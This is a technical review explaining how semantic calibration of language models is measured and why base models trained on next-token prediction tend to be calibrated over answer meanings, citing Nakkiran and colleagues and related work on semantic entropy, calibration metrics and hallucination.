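# Semantic calibration in base language models and its loss after post-training

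## How sampled answers become probabilities over meanings

A language model is semantically calibrated when the probability it assigns to the meaning of its most likely answer matches how often that answer is right. To measure this, researchers ask the model the same question many times, group the replies that mean the same thing, and take the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. Among questions where that share is about 70%, the largest group should hold the right answer about 70% of the time, and the match should be as good at every other level of confidence. Models trained only to predict text often come close to this, although nobody trained them for it. Much of the later training that turns them into assistants disrupts this calibration.

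A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and writes an answer by drawing one token after another. A base model has had only pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example responses. Many developers then use comparisons between pairs of responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well on it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from checking the final answer and is usually 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Some papers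 use "base" for any starting checkpoint, meaning the model an experiment begins with, even if it has already had instruction tuning. Such a checkpoint may behave quite differently from a true base model.

Pretraining and SFT both minimize log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Expected log loss is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. For example, if something happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61 (in natural logarithms), while one who always says 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.76. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. The rewards in RLHF and RLVR are not guaranteed to have it.

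### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be excellent in one respect and useless in another. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Three ways of assigning confidences to those answers illustrate the difference.

| Confidences | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.50 |
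| 0.99 on the six right answers, 0.90 on the four wrong ones | 0.60 | 0.95 | no | 1.00 |
| 0.8 on five answers (four right), 0.4 on the other five (two right) | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the confidence assigned to them. Calibration compares each level of confidence with the frequency of right answers at that level. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

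The flat 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the errors. The scores of 0.99 and 0.90 separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but every answer scored 0.90 is wrong. Work on uncertainty over meanings has focused on discrimination and mostly left calibration unassessed, a gap that Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. A high AUROC in that literature is therefore not evidence of calibration.

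### Why token probabilities are not enough

Base models are typically calibrated on single tokens, meaning that a token given a probability of 0.3 comes next about 30% of the time. This is enough for multiple-choice questions, because each answer is a single-token letter, so the probabilities of A, B, C and D are the probabilities of the four answers.

With an open question, the probability of a token no longer matches the probability of an answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a 2025 Apple study by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, gives the example of asking for the capital of France. A model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris". These replies begin with different tokens, and the probability of "It" only measures how likely the reply is to start that way. The reply could still go on to name Rome. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*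 (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) had made the same point about GPT-3. Its token probabilities describe uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, so when a claim has many paraphrases, each one can have a low probability.

One might hope that calibrated tokens add up to calibrated meanings, since the probability of a string is just the product of its token probabilities. They need not. Token calibration is an average over many contexts, and errors that cancel in an average can survive in a product. Imagine a model that gives 0.5 to a first token that occurs 10% of the time, and then 0.5 to a second token that occurs 90% of the time. Over the two positions together its 0.5s come true half the time, as they should. But it gives the two-token answer a probability of 0.25, and that answer occurs 9% of the time. (A model whose every conditional probability was exactly right would have no such problem,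 but calibration asks for much less than that.)

### The probability of a meaning

To define calibration over meanings one needs a rule for deciding which strings count as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues call it a collapsing function and write it B. It takes a question x and an answer string z and returns a meaning class. The probability of class k is then

π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all strings z for which B(x, z) = k.

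The cluster mass of a class is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, all of which share a meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses this sum and illustrates it with a model that gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so their class has a mass of 0.9.

Write k* for the class with the largest mass. That mass, π(k* | x), is the model's semantic confidence on the question. Its semantic accuracy is 1 if the reference answer y falls in class k*, and 0 if it does not. The model is confidence-calibrated on a set of questions when

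E[ 1{B(x, y) = k*} − π(k* | x) | π(k* | x) ] = 0,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. In words: among the questions with confidence c, the top class is right in a fraction c of cases, for every value of c that occurs.

The definition covers only the top class, so the masses of the other classes could be badly wrong. It depends on the set of questions, since a model may be calibrated on trivia but not on arithmetic. It also depends on B, because a different rule for which answers count as the same produces different classes and can change whether the model counts as calibrated. The definition concerns frequencies, and it does not settle whether a calibrated cluster mass is also a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition.

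Nobody can compute the sum directly because it covers infinitely many strings, as *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) notes. Lin and colleagues add that for a complex claim, it is hard even to say which strings belong in the sum. Sampling avoids listing them all by drawing answers from the model and counting how many fall in each class.

### The measurement, step by step

Nakkiran and colleagues take up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions that its makers selected for difficulty. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level math problems.

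A base model continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt shows it what an answer looks like by giving five solved examples from the dataset before the new question. The examples come in different styles: a bare word or number, a full sentence, or, for mathematics, a chain of thought (written reasoning before the final answer). In the sentence style, the researchers deliberately varied the phrasing of the examples, so the model produces many wordings of the same answer, which then need to be grouped by meaning.

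They draw 50 responses to each question at temperature 1. Temperature flattens or sharpens the token probabilities before each draw, and at 1 it leaves them unchanged, so the samples come from the model's own distribution. Sampling settings vary between studies. Farquhar and colleagues also sample at temperature 1, but they exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which slightly changes the distribution they measure.

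The collapsing function then processes the responses in two stages. The first reduces each response to a short answer. Simple text processing is enough for bare answers and chains of thought. For sentences, a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, extracts the core answer under instructions to write numbers as digits, expand abbreviations and never correct a mistake. Correcting mistakes would inflate both agreement and accuracy. The second stage applies only outside mathematics, where extracted answers can still differ in wording but not in meaning, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". The same Qwen model receives the question and two responses and judges whether they agree on the answer, and the researchers group the responses accordingly.

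The estimate of semantic confidence is the share of the 50 responses that fall in the largest class. The last step is to check whether that class matches the reference answer.

Suppose a model gives 50 sampled responses to the question "What is the capital of Australia?". Of these, 18 are "Canberra", 7 are "It's Canberra", 6 are "The capital is Canberra", 15 name Sydney in some wording, and 4 name Melbourne. The Canberra class has 31 members, so the semantic confidence is 31/50, or 0.62. Counting exact strings would give "Canberra" only 0.36. The reference answer is Canberra, so the semantic accuracy is 1, and the question adds the pair (0.62, 1) to the dataset.

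Semantic accuracy thus measures how often the largest class is right. A user who draws a single response to this question gets Canberra 62% of the time, but the question counts as correct because Canberra is the largest class. Other studies decide differently whether a question counts as correct. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes two common practices. One is to grade a separate greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most likely token at every step. The other is to grade every sample and give the question the majority verdict. Either can disagree with a grade of the largest class. The greedy answer may belong to a smaller class, in which case the confidence and the grade describe different answers. And if the right class holds 40% of the samples while the other 60% are scattered over many wrong answers, the majority verdict is "wrong"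 although the largest class is right. Calibration figures from papers that use different grading methods are therefore not directly comparable.

### From many questions to one diagram

Judging calibration takes many questions, because a single pair such as (0.62, 1) cannot show whether it is good or bad. The standard plot is a reliability diagram, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. The classic version, which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) sets out, sorts the questions into bins by confidence and plots the average accuracy in each bin. Suppose 120 out of 1,000 questions have a confidence near 0.6, and the top class is right on 72 of them. Accuracy is then 60%, and the point lies on the diagonal. If another 200 have a confidence near 0.9 and the top class is right on 150, accuracy is 75%,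 so the point lies below the diagonal and the model is overconfident there. Points above the diagonal mean underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. In the example, the bin near 0.9 adds 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 to the ECE, and the bin near 0.6 adds nothing.

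With bins, a tiny change in confidence can move a question into a different bin and change the measured error. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore use SmoothECE, a version without bins. At each point t between 0 and 1, it takes every question's residual (accuracy minus confidence), weights the residuals by a bell curve centred on t, and averages them. The error is the integral of the absolute values of these averages over t. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the bell curve reflects at 0 and 1, which reduces distortion at the ends of the scale, and that the original method chooses the curve's width automatically.

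Nakkiran and colleagues instead fix the bandwidth at 0.05, so that their numbers resemble ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide. This slightly weakens the guarantee. Let d be the distance to calibration, roughly the smallest average shift in the confidences that would make them calibrated. At this bandwidth, the smoothed error lies between d − 0.05 and 21d, so d can be about 0.05 even when the smoothed error is close to zero. Their diagrams use the same smoothing to draw a continuous curve, mark the average confidence and accuracy with a cross, and show histograms of the confidences of right and wrong answers underneath.

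### Errors in the grouping

The judge can fail by splitting one meaning into several classes or by merging different meanings into one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that splits lower the measured confidence and merges raise it. If the judge in the Australian example put the six full sentences in a class of their own, the confidence would fall from 0.62 to 0.50, but the top class would still be correct. Over many questions, such splits make a calibrated model look underconfident. Merging Canberra with Sydney would raise the confidence to 0.92.

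Kuhn and colleagues grouped answers with a smaller model trained to detect entailment, counting two answers as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question. They labelled 300 generations by hand and found that the model was correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* cites audits in which language-model judges were about 94% accurate on short factual questions, and most of the errors came from splitting long-winded refusals into separate groups. These accuracies are high, but they are for short answers, where equivalence is easiest to judge.

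Whether two answers have the same meaning can depend on context. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some responses gave a full date and others only the year, and the clustering put them in different classes, which would have been correct in another context.

The classes also depend on how pairwise verdicts are combined. Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of each existing class. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) instead links every pair judged equivalent and treats each connected group as a class, so a single false link can merge two large classes.

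Errors are worse when they depend on the answer. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, note that a judge's reliability varies with features such as length. If one meaning tends to come in short replies and another in long ones, the judge recognizes paraphrases of the first more reliably. They study very weak judges, whose advantage over uninformative verdicts shrinks as n^(−β) as the number of samples n grows. With three meanings and a judge equally sensitive to all of them, the entropy of the meanings (a measure of their spread) can be estimated for any β below 3/4. With unequal sensitivities, the limit drops to 5/8 in almost every case, even if the researcher knows the judge's exact sensitivity to each meaning, because correcting a verdict requires knowing which meaning the answer has. The theorem shows that knowing a judge's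 error rates is not enough to make uneven errors harmless. It does not quantify the harm in practice, since a judge that is right 94% of the time is far stronger than the judges it covers.

### The largest share is too large

Even with a perfect judge, the measurement tends to overestimate the probability of the class it picks. It picks the class with the most samples, which is more likely to be one that by chance received more samples than its probability predicts. If the class were chosen before sampling, its share of the samples would equal its probability on average.

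When two classes each have a mass of exactly 0.5, sampling is like tossing a fair coin. After 50 tosses, the leading side has about 28 on average, so the largest share averages 0.56 instead of 0.5. With 8 samples, it averages 0.64. If the correct answer is equally likely to be either class, the top class is right no more than half the time, so a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on such questions. Small samples also raise the lowest possible value of the largest share. If all 8 responses differ in meaning, it is still 0.125, whereas with 50 samples it can be as low as 0.02.

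Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, prove that the bias is always upwards and call it the winner's curse, a term from auction theory. The bias shrinks quickly once one class is clearly larger than the others. To correct for it, they choose the class using half of the samples and measure its share in the other half. This share is an unbiased estimate of the chosen class's mass, but the chosen class is sometimes not the largest, and then the estimate is on average below the true top mass.

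They tried both versions on five commercial models and three benchmarks, drawing 50 samples per question. The held-out version gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations, by between 0.006 and 0.02. The errors ranged from 0.17 to 0.69, so the winner's curse explains very little of them at this sample size. It would matter more for a model with a true error of 0.02. The lower ECE is not necessarily more accurate, because these models were overconfident, and any method that reduces the confidences will make an overconfident model look better calibrated. Wang and colleagues show that for questions with a moderate gap between the top two classes, the held-out version overcorrects, giving an error further from the true value than the ordinary version does.

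### Semantic entropy and other scores

Cluster mass is not the best-known quantity that researchers compute from grouped answers. That is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced:

SE(x) = −Σ π(k | x) log π(k | x), summed over all meaning classes k.

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers spread over more meanings. In the example with Paris and London, the entropy is 0.94 over strings and 0.33 over meanings. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version that uses only the share of samples with each meaning, so it works even when a company does not release its model's token probabilities. They wanted to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over strings.

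Those results are about discrimination. Entropy cannot by itself be calibrated in the sense defined above, because it is not a probability of being right. Two questions can share a confidence of 0.6 and differ widely in entropy, which is 0.67 if a single rival class holds the remaining 0.4 and 1.59 if ten classes hold 0.04 each. *BaseCal* (2026) has to rescale semantic entropy to run from 0 to 1 before computing an ECE, so the result depends partly on the rescaling. Entropy also has its own small-sample bias, which, like the winner's curse, makes the model look more certain than it is. *Intent Factored Generation* notes that the usual estimate is too low by an amount of order 1/n, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) finds underestimation at typical sample sizes. With two equally likely classes and 8 samples, the expected estimate is 0.63, while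 the true value is 0.69.

Neither confidence nor entropy can be used to detect a consistent error on a single question. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times has a confidence of 1 and an entropy of 0. A calibration measurement reflects the error, but only because it compares the model's answers with reference answers across a dataset.

The measure closest to cluster mass is empirical semantic confidence, which Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) use in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*. It is the number of samples in a class divided by the total, which is how Nakkiran and colleagues estimate cluster mass. The 2026 paper by the same group compares it with six other scores, which can behave quite differently. One of them adds up the likelihoods of the sampled answers in each class after correcting for length, by taking the nth root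 of the probability of an answer with n tokens. A ten-token sentence with a probability of 0.01 then counts as 0.63, more than a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5. The correction keeps long answers from counting for almost nothing, but the total for a class is no longer the probability that the model will give an answer with that meaning. Cluster mass may therefore be calibrated even when such a score is not.

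## How well calibrated base models are

Nakkiran and colleagues made the broadest measurement of semantic calibration in base models. They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including 28 base models (15 Qwen, seven Gemma, four Mistral and two Llama). Up to 224 of these evaluations cover base models answering directly, across four datasets and two answer styles. The rest cover tuned models and models that reason before answering, which are often poorly calibrated.

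The one-word and sentence styles require the model to answer a math problem without writing out any steps. One solved example in the GSM8K prompts is about a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The answer is "72" in the one-word style and "Natalia sold 72 clips in April and May combined." in the sentence style. Answering a new problem this way is hard, but a model that is usually wrong can still be calibrated if its confidence is low enough.

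### Errors on short answers

Nearly all the combinations turned out well calibrated, on trivia as well as on mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues judge this from the reliability diagrams and the spread of the errors, without a numerical cutoff. Their results for individual models give a better idea of what "well calibrated" means. These are the smoothed calibration errors of five base models on OpenMathInstruct-2, the set of mostly competition-level problems:

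| Base model | One-word answers | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.019 | 0.043 |

An error of 0.02 means confidence and accuracy differ by about two percentage points on average. That is close to the smallest error the method can detect, because with 10,000 questions even a perfectly calibrated model could have a smoothed error of up to about 0.01 by chance.

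The winner's curse can add more. Wang and colleagues derive its approximate size on hard questions. If the two leading classes have equal masses that add up to p, the largest share among n samples exceeds the true mass of either class by about 0.4 × √(p/n) on average. For example, if two answers have a mass of 10% each and the rest is scattered, the leading answer among 50 samples gets 12.5% on average. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look overconfident by 2.5 percentage points on such questions.

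Smoothing can also make the error look too small, because gaps in opposite directions at neighbouring confidences partly cancel. A model with a smoothed error of 0.02 could have a distance to calibration as high as 0.07. Even 0.07 is far below the errors Wang and colleagues measured for commercial models, although they used different benchmarks.

In at least one clear exception, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, is poorly calibrated on GSM8K when it answers in sentences. Its small size alone doesn't explain this, since Nakkiran and colleagues describe even models with a billion parameters or fewer as remarkably well calibrated overall. Such consistency across models is unusual for neural networks. Image classifiers, for example, range from well calibrated to severely overconfident.

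The wording of the answers makes little difference to calibration. In the table, the two styles' calibration errors differ by at most 0.024, and sentences have the larger error for three of the five models. Some of the difference may come from the measurement, because for math problems only the sentence style needs a second language model to extract the answer. Varied sentences spread an answer's probability over many strings, but the sum over those strings matches the frequency of right answers about as well as the probability of a bare number does.

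### Calibration and model size

Larger base models answer more questions correctly, but they are no better calibrated in these experiments. Developers rarely publish how much data and computing power they used, so Nakkiran and colleagues use semantic accuracy as a proxy for scale and plot calibration error against it. They find no correlation for base models that answer directly. The Qwen3 models in the table are a small example. With one-word answers, their calibration error is 0.018 at 4 billion parameters and 0.030 at 14 billion. The results are evidence against a large improvement with size, but a slight one could easily go unnoticed because most of the errors are already close to the limit of the measurement.

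Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions did find that calibration improves with size. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative benchmark. The prompt listed the options with letters, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter. Calibration was better in larger models, and when the prompt included five solved examples instead of none.

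Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial that the model could see the answer options. They would not have expected calibrated answers without the options, because probability would be split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Grouping answers by meaning removes this problem. The results of Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that it was the main obstacle to calibration, at least for short answers.

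Model size affects calibration on lettered options but not on free answers, perhaps partly because small models handle the lettered format badly. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia, a suite of eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public text in the same order. When the models predicted the next token of ordinary text, their calibration error was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, every model scored barely above chance, but calibration error fell steadily as size increased.

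A model that picks the right letter 25% of the time is calibrated only if it gives the letter it ranks highest a probability of about 25%. The larger Pythia models were not much more accurate than the smaller ones, but they came closer to this because they were less confident. A short answer after five solved examples is perhaps more like ordinary text, which even small models predict with reasonable calibration.

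One of Zhu and colleagues' results fits this explanation less well. When the models predicted the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, calibration improved clearly with size, although the task had no lettered options. The two studies differ in several ways that could matter. Zhu and colleagues scored a single token without grouping answers by meaning, and their smallest model is about a seventh the size of Nakkiran and colleagues' smallest. Calibration may improve with size among very small models and then level off. Giving the same base models the same questions with and without lettered options would test the explanation more directly.

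Nakkiran and colleagues also cite a later version of *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) as evidence that base models become better calibrated with scale. The 2024 version doesn't support this, because it covers 14 models tuned for chat and finds no correlation between their accuracy and their calibration error.

Other comparisons also show that accuracy and calibration can vary independently. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between the two across the tasks in BIG-Bench. Zhu and colleagues tracked a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through training and found that its calibration error on ordinary text settled at a low level early on, while its accuracy kept rising.

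### The top answer and the average question

Semantic calibration concerns only the top class. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the results for base models support treating Canberra's 62% as the frequency with which such top answers are correct. They don't support treating Sydney's 30% the same way, because second-place answers with 30% of the samples could be right 10% or 35% of the time without changing the measurement.

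A stronger property, full calibration, covers all the classes at once. Write π(x) for the list of masses that the model gives to all classes on question x, and e(x, y) for a list with a 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Full calibration requires

E[ e(x, y) − π(x) | π(x) ] = 0.

Full calibration requires that, among questions with exactly the same list of masses, each class is correct at a rate equal to its mass. Hardly any two open-ended questions share a whole list, so there is almost nothing to average over. Nakkiran and colleagues note that even estimating full calibration is computationally infeasible with many classes, and they consider full calibration too strong a property to expect in general.

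The result is also an average over questions. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on each of 100 trivia questions, half about history and half about sport. If it answers 90% of the history questions and 50% of the sport questions correctly, it is perfectly calibrated on the whole set but badly calibrated on each topic. Nakkiran and colleagues partly rule out this kind of cancellation by measuring each dataset separately and finding that a single model can be calibrated on several of them. Overconfidence on trivia therefore cannot be offset by underconfidence on mathematics in their results. Errors could still cancel between topics within TriviaQA, so a user who asks only about sport would need a separate measurement.

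### Misconceptions, prompts and longer texts

All four datasets consist of questions with short reference answers that mostly match what a well-informed writer would say. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only where the questions resemble the pretraining data. They assume that pretraining text is large and varied enough for a model to behave as if it had been trained only on questions like those in GSM8K, for example.

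Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common human misconceptions, as a case where base models may be poorly calibrated. Next-token training teaches a model to predict what people write, so if most texts that address a question repeat the same mistake, a model that predicts those texts well will give most of its probability to an answer that is scored as wrong. They did not test this, but Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA. However, their prompts included the true answer among the lettered options, and choosing it may be much easier than producing it unprompted. Calibration can also be sensitive to the format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one of the options with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration became significantly worse.

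Each prompt also included five solved examples. Calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with examples, so a base model that receives a bare question might be less well calibrated than the table suggests. It might also continue with another question instead of answering.

Results for short answers do not carry over to long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested a different kind of calibration on base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Pythia families. They call a model entropy calibrated if its average uncertainty while writing its own text equals its average log loss on human-written text. They gave each model the beginning of a Wikipedia article, a story or a program and let it write up to 1,024 tokens. In all three families, uncertainty per token rose above the log loss as the text grew longer, which means the text became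 too random and therefore less coherent.

Scale reduces this error very little. Cao and colleagues fitted power laws relating the error to model size, and the exponents for articles and stories averaged about −0.05. Even with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. The improvement for code was moderate, with an exponent of about −0.3.

These findings need not conflict with good semantic calibration, even though both studies include Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. When a model writes a long text, it continues from its own slightly faulty output, so errors build up. A short answer ends before much of that can happen. A model could also vary its wording too much and still give each answer the right total probability. Cao and colleagues do show that calibration on one-line answers does not imply an accurate distribution over whole pages.

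### Leaked questions and instruction-like pretraining

The pretraining data of these models may contain some of the test questions. TriviaQA dates from 2017 and GSM8K from 2021, years before most of the models. If a model has memorized the correct answer to a question, it gives that answer in nearly every sample. Its confidence and accuracy on that question are then both about 1, so the question adds almost no calibration error. This can make a model look better calibrated than it would be on new questions. For example, if a model had memorized half the questions and had a calibration error of 0.06 on the rest, its error over the whole set would be about 0.03.

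Release dates allow a partial check on whether memorization explains the good calibration. Mixtral-8x7B came out in December 2023, before OpenMathInstruct-2 existed, and its calibration errors on that dataset are 0.019 and 0.043. It cannot have memorized the dataset, but it may have seen the older problems used to generate it. About 16% of OpenMathInstruct-2 derives from GSM8K, so the two math datasets are not entirely independent tests. Memorization is also a poor explanation for good calibration at intermediate confidences. If an answer appears in only 40% of the samples, the model has not simply learned it by heart, yet good calibration requires accuracy on such questions to be near 40%.

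Nakkiran and colleagues found that some base models, especially Qwen models, wrote out their reasoning even after five examples that gave only the answer. This suggests that their pretraining data contained many worked solutions, perhaps in the style of an assistant's replies, which makes it hard to say how "base" these models are. For one-word answers to math problems, the researchers discarded every response with more than about 15 characters before the first line break. The measured confidence is therefore the top answer's share of the short responses, which can differ from the cluster mass, which counts all responses.

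Outsiders cannot check what most model families were pretrained on. Cao and colleagues note that only Pythia, of the four families in their study, has public training details. They suspect that recent families also went through a stage near the end of pretraining with less varied, higher-quality text. The training objective in that stage is still to predict the next token. But if a tuned model wrote some of the text, the base model would learn how often the tuned model gives each answer, and those frequencies may be miscalibrated. The Pythia models would allow a cleaner test, but Nakkiran and colleagues did not include them.

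### Evidence from other groups

No independent replication that uses true base models and groups answers by meaning seems to have appeared by late 2026. Wang and colleagues tested commercial models that had gone through post-training, so their study does not count as one.

*BaseCal* provides the closest evidence, but it is indirect. The method uses signals from a base model to estimate the confidence of its tuned version. Across five datasets and three model families, this reduced calibration error by an average of 42.9% compared with the best other methods that need no labelled answers. We would expect this improvement if base models retain better calibrated probabilities than their tuned versions. But the base model is scoring answers that another model wrote, and its error can still be large even if it is lower than that of other methods. The ranking might also change with other models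 or methods. The claim that base models are semantically calibrated on their own short answers therefore rests mainly on one study, though that study covers 28 models from four families.

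## Why next-token training can produce calibration over meanings

Pretraining only lowers the log loss on the next token. It doesn't group answers by meaning or compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues propose how this could still produce semantic calibration. If a model's confidence in its top meaning doesn't match its accuracy, a simple change to its answer probabilities would lower its log loss. Long training on that loss should already have made any such change that is easy for the model to learn.

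A language model produces its answer one token at a time, which complicates calibration over meanings. To give a meaning less probability, the model has to adjust the probabilities for its first word, often before anything in the answer reveals which meaning is coming. It can do this only if it can predict its own answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove some steps of this argument, assume others, and test the conclusion on real models.

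### Miscalibration raises the log loss

Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 70% on a large set of questions, but its top class is right on only 60% of them. Consider just the yes-or-no prediction that the reference answer falls in the top class. Its expected log loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats,

where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would be

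−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats,

a saving of 0.023 nats per question.

The same saving is available in pretraining, which scores exact strings rather than yes-or-no predictions. The log loss on a string is the loss on whether it is in the top class plus the loss on which string it is, given its class. Suppose the model multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by one factor and the probability of every other string by another. The ratio between the probabilities of "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" stays the same, and so does the second part of the loss. The loss on the whole string therefore falls by the same 0.023 nats. Next-token training lowers this loss because the loss on a string is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

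Statisticians call this kind of change an exponential tilt. In the notation used earlier, where B assigns strings to meaning classes and k* is the top class, the tilted model is

p_τ(z | x) = p(z | x) · exp(τ · 1{B(x, z) = k*}) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tilt multiplies the odds of the top class by exp(τ). Going from 70% to 60% changes the odds from 7/3 to 3/2, so exp(τ) is 9/14, or about 0.64. The size of the tilt may depend on the confidence, which lets a model lower its 70% confidences while raising its 40% ones. Nakkiran and colleagues allow any function of the confidence with values between −1 and 1.

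Now take all the questions on which the model has confidence c, and let a be its accuracy on them. Apart from a constant, the expected log loss after a tilt of size τ is

L(τ) = −aτ + ln(1 − c + c · exp(τ)).

The slope of this function at τ = 0 is c − a, the model's confidence minus its accuracy. If the model is overconfident, the slope is positive and a small negative tilt lowers the loss. If it is underconfident, a small positive tilt lowers it. When c equals a, the slope is zero, and because the function is convex, no tilt of any size lowers the loss.

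The same reasoning applies at every level of confidence, so a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated exactly when no confidence-dependent tilt lowers its expected log loss. This is Theorem 7 of Nakkiran and colleagues, who call such a model locally loss-optimal with respect to these tilts. The optimality is only local, so the model's loss can still be far above the lowest possible. For example, a model that is right on 10% of questions and has a confidence of 10% on all of them meets the condition.

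Theorem 7 holds for any model, any set of questions and any rule for grouping answers. It builds on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which studies classifiers and also covers models that are only nearly optimal. For yes-or-no predictions, that paper considers corrections that vary gradually with the predicted log odds. If the best such correction would lower the log loss by at most ε, then the smooth calibration error, which is closely related to the smoothed error described earlier, is at most √(ε/2). For example, if the best correction would lower the loss by at most 0.0002 nats, the error is at most 0.01.

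Because of the square root, small calibration errors raise the loss very little. In the example, overconfidence of ten percentage points adds 0.023 nats, but 62% confidence with 60% accuracy adds only 0.0008. Removing the last few points of error would therefore barely improve the loss. This is consistent with the small errors that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models, although part of those errors may come from the measurement.

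### A simpler argument with a weaker conclusion

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use almost the same calculation. They fix a threshold and consider all responses whose probability under the model is above it. Let δ be the difference between how often the model produces such responses and how often they occur in the training distribution. If the model multiplies the probabilities of these responses by a factor s, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. For example, if 80% of the model's own responses lie above the threshold but only 70% of the training responses do, the model can lower its loss by making those responses less likely. If no choice of s lowers the loss, δ is zero.

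This is a tilt with s in place of exp(τ), but we can infer much less from it about confidence in meanings. The factor is the same for every prompt, so excess probability on some questions can offset a shortfall on others. The threshold also applies to strings, so "Canberra" might be above it and "The capital is Canberra" below it. Kalai and colleagues point out that δ is a weaker measure than ECE, and that a model could reach δ = 0 without knowing the language by giving every plausible string the same probability.

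The weak property is enough for them to show that base models will make factual errors. They prove a lower bound on the error rate that shrinks as δ grows, so a model that makes no errors has to be miscalibrated. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

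A semantically calibrated model can still give mostly wrong answers. A model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Its confidence in its top date is then 1/365, and that date is right about 1 time in 365, so the model is well calibrated even though nearly every date it gives is wrong.

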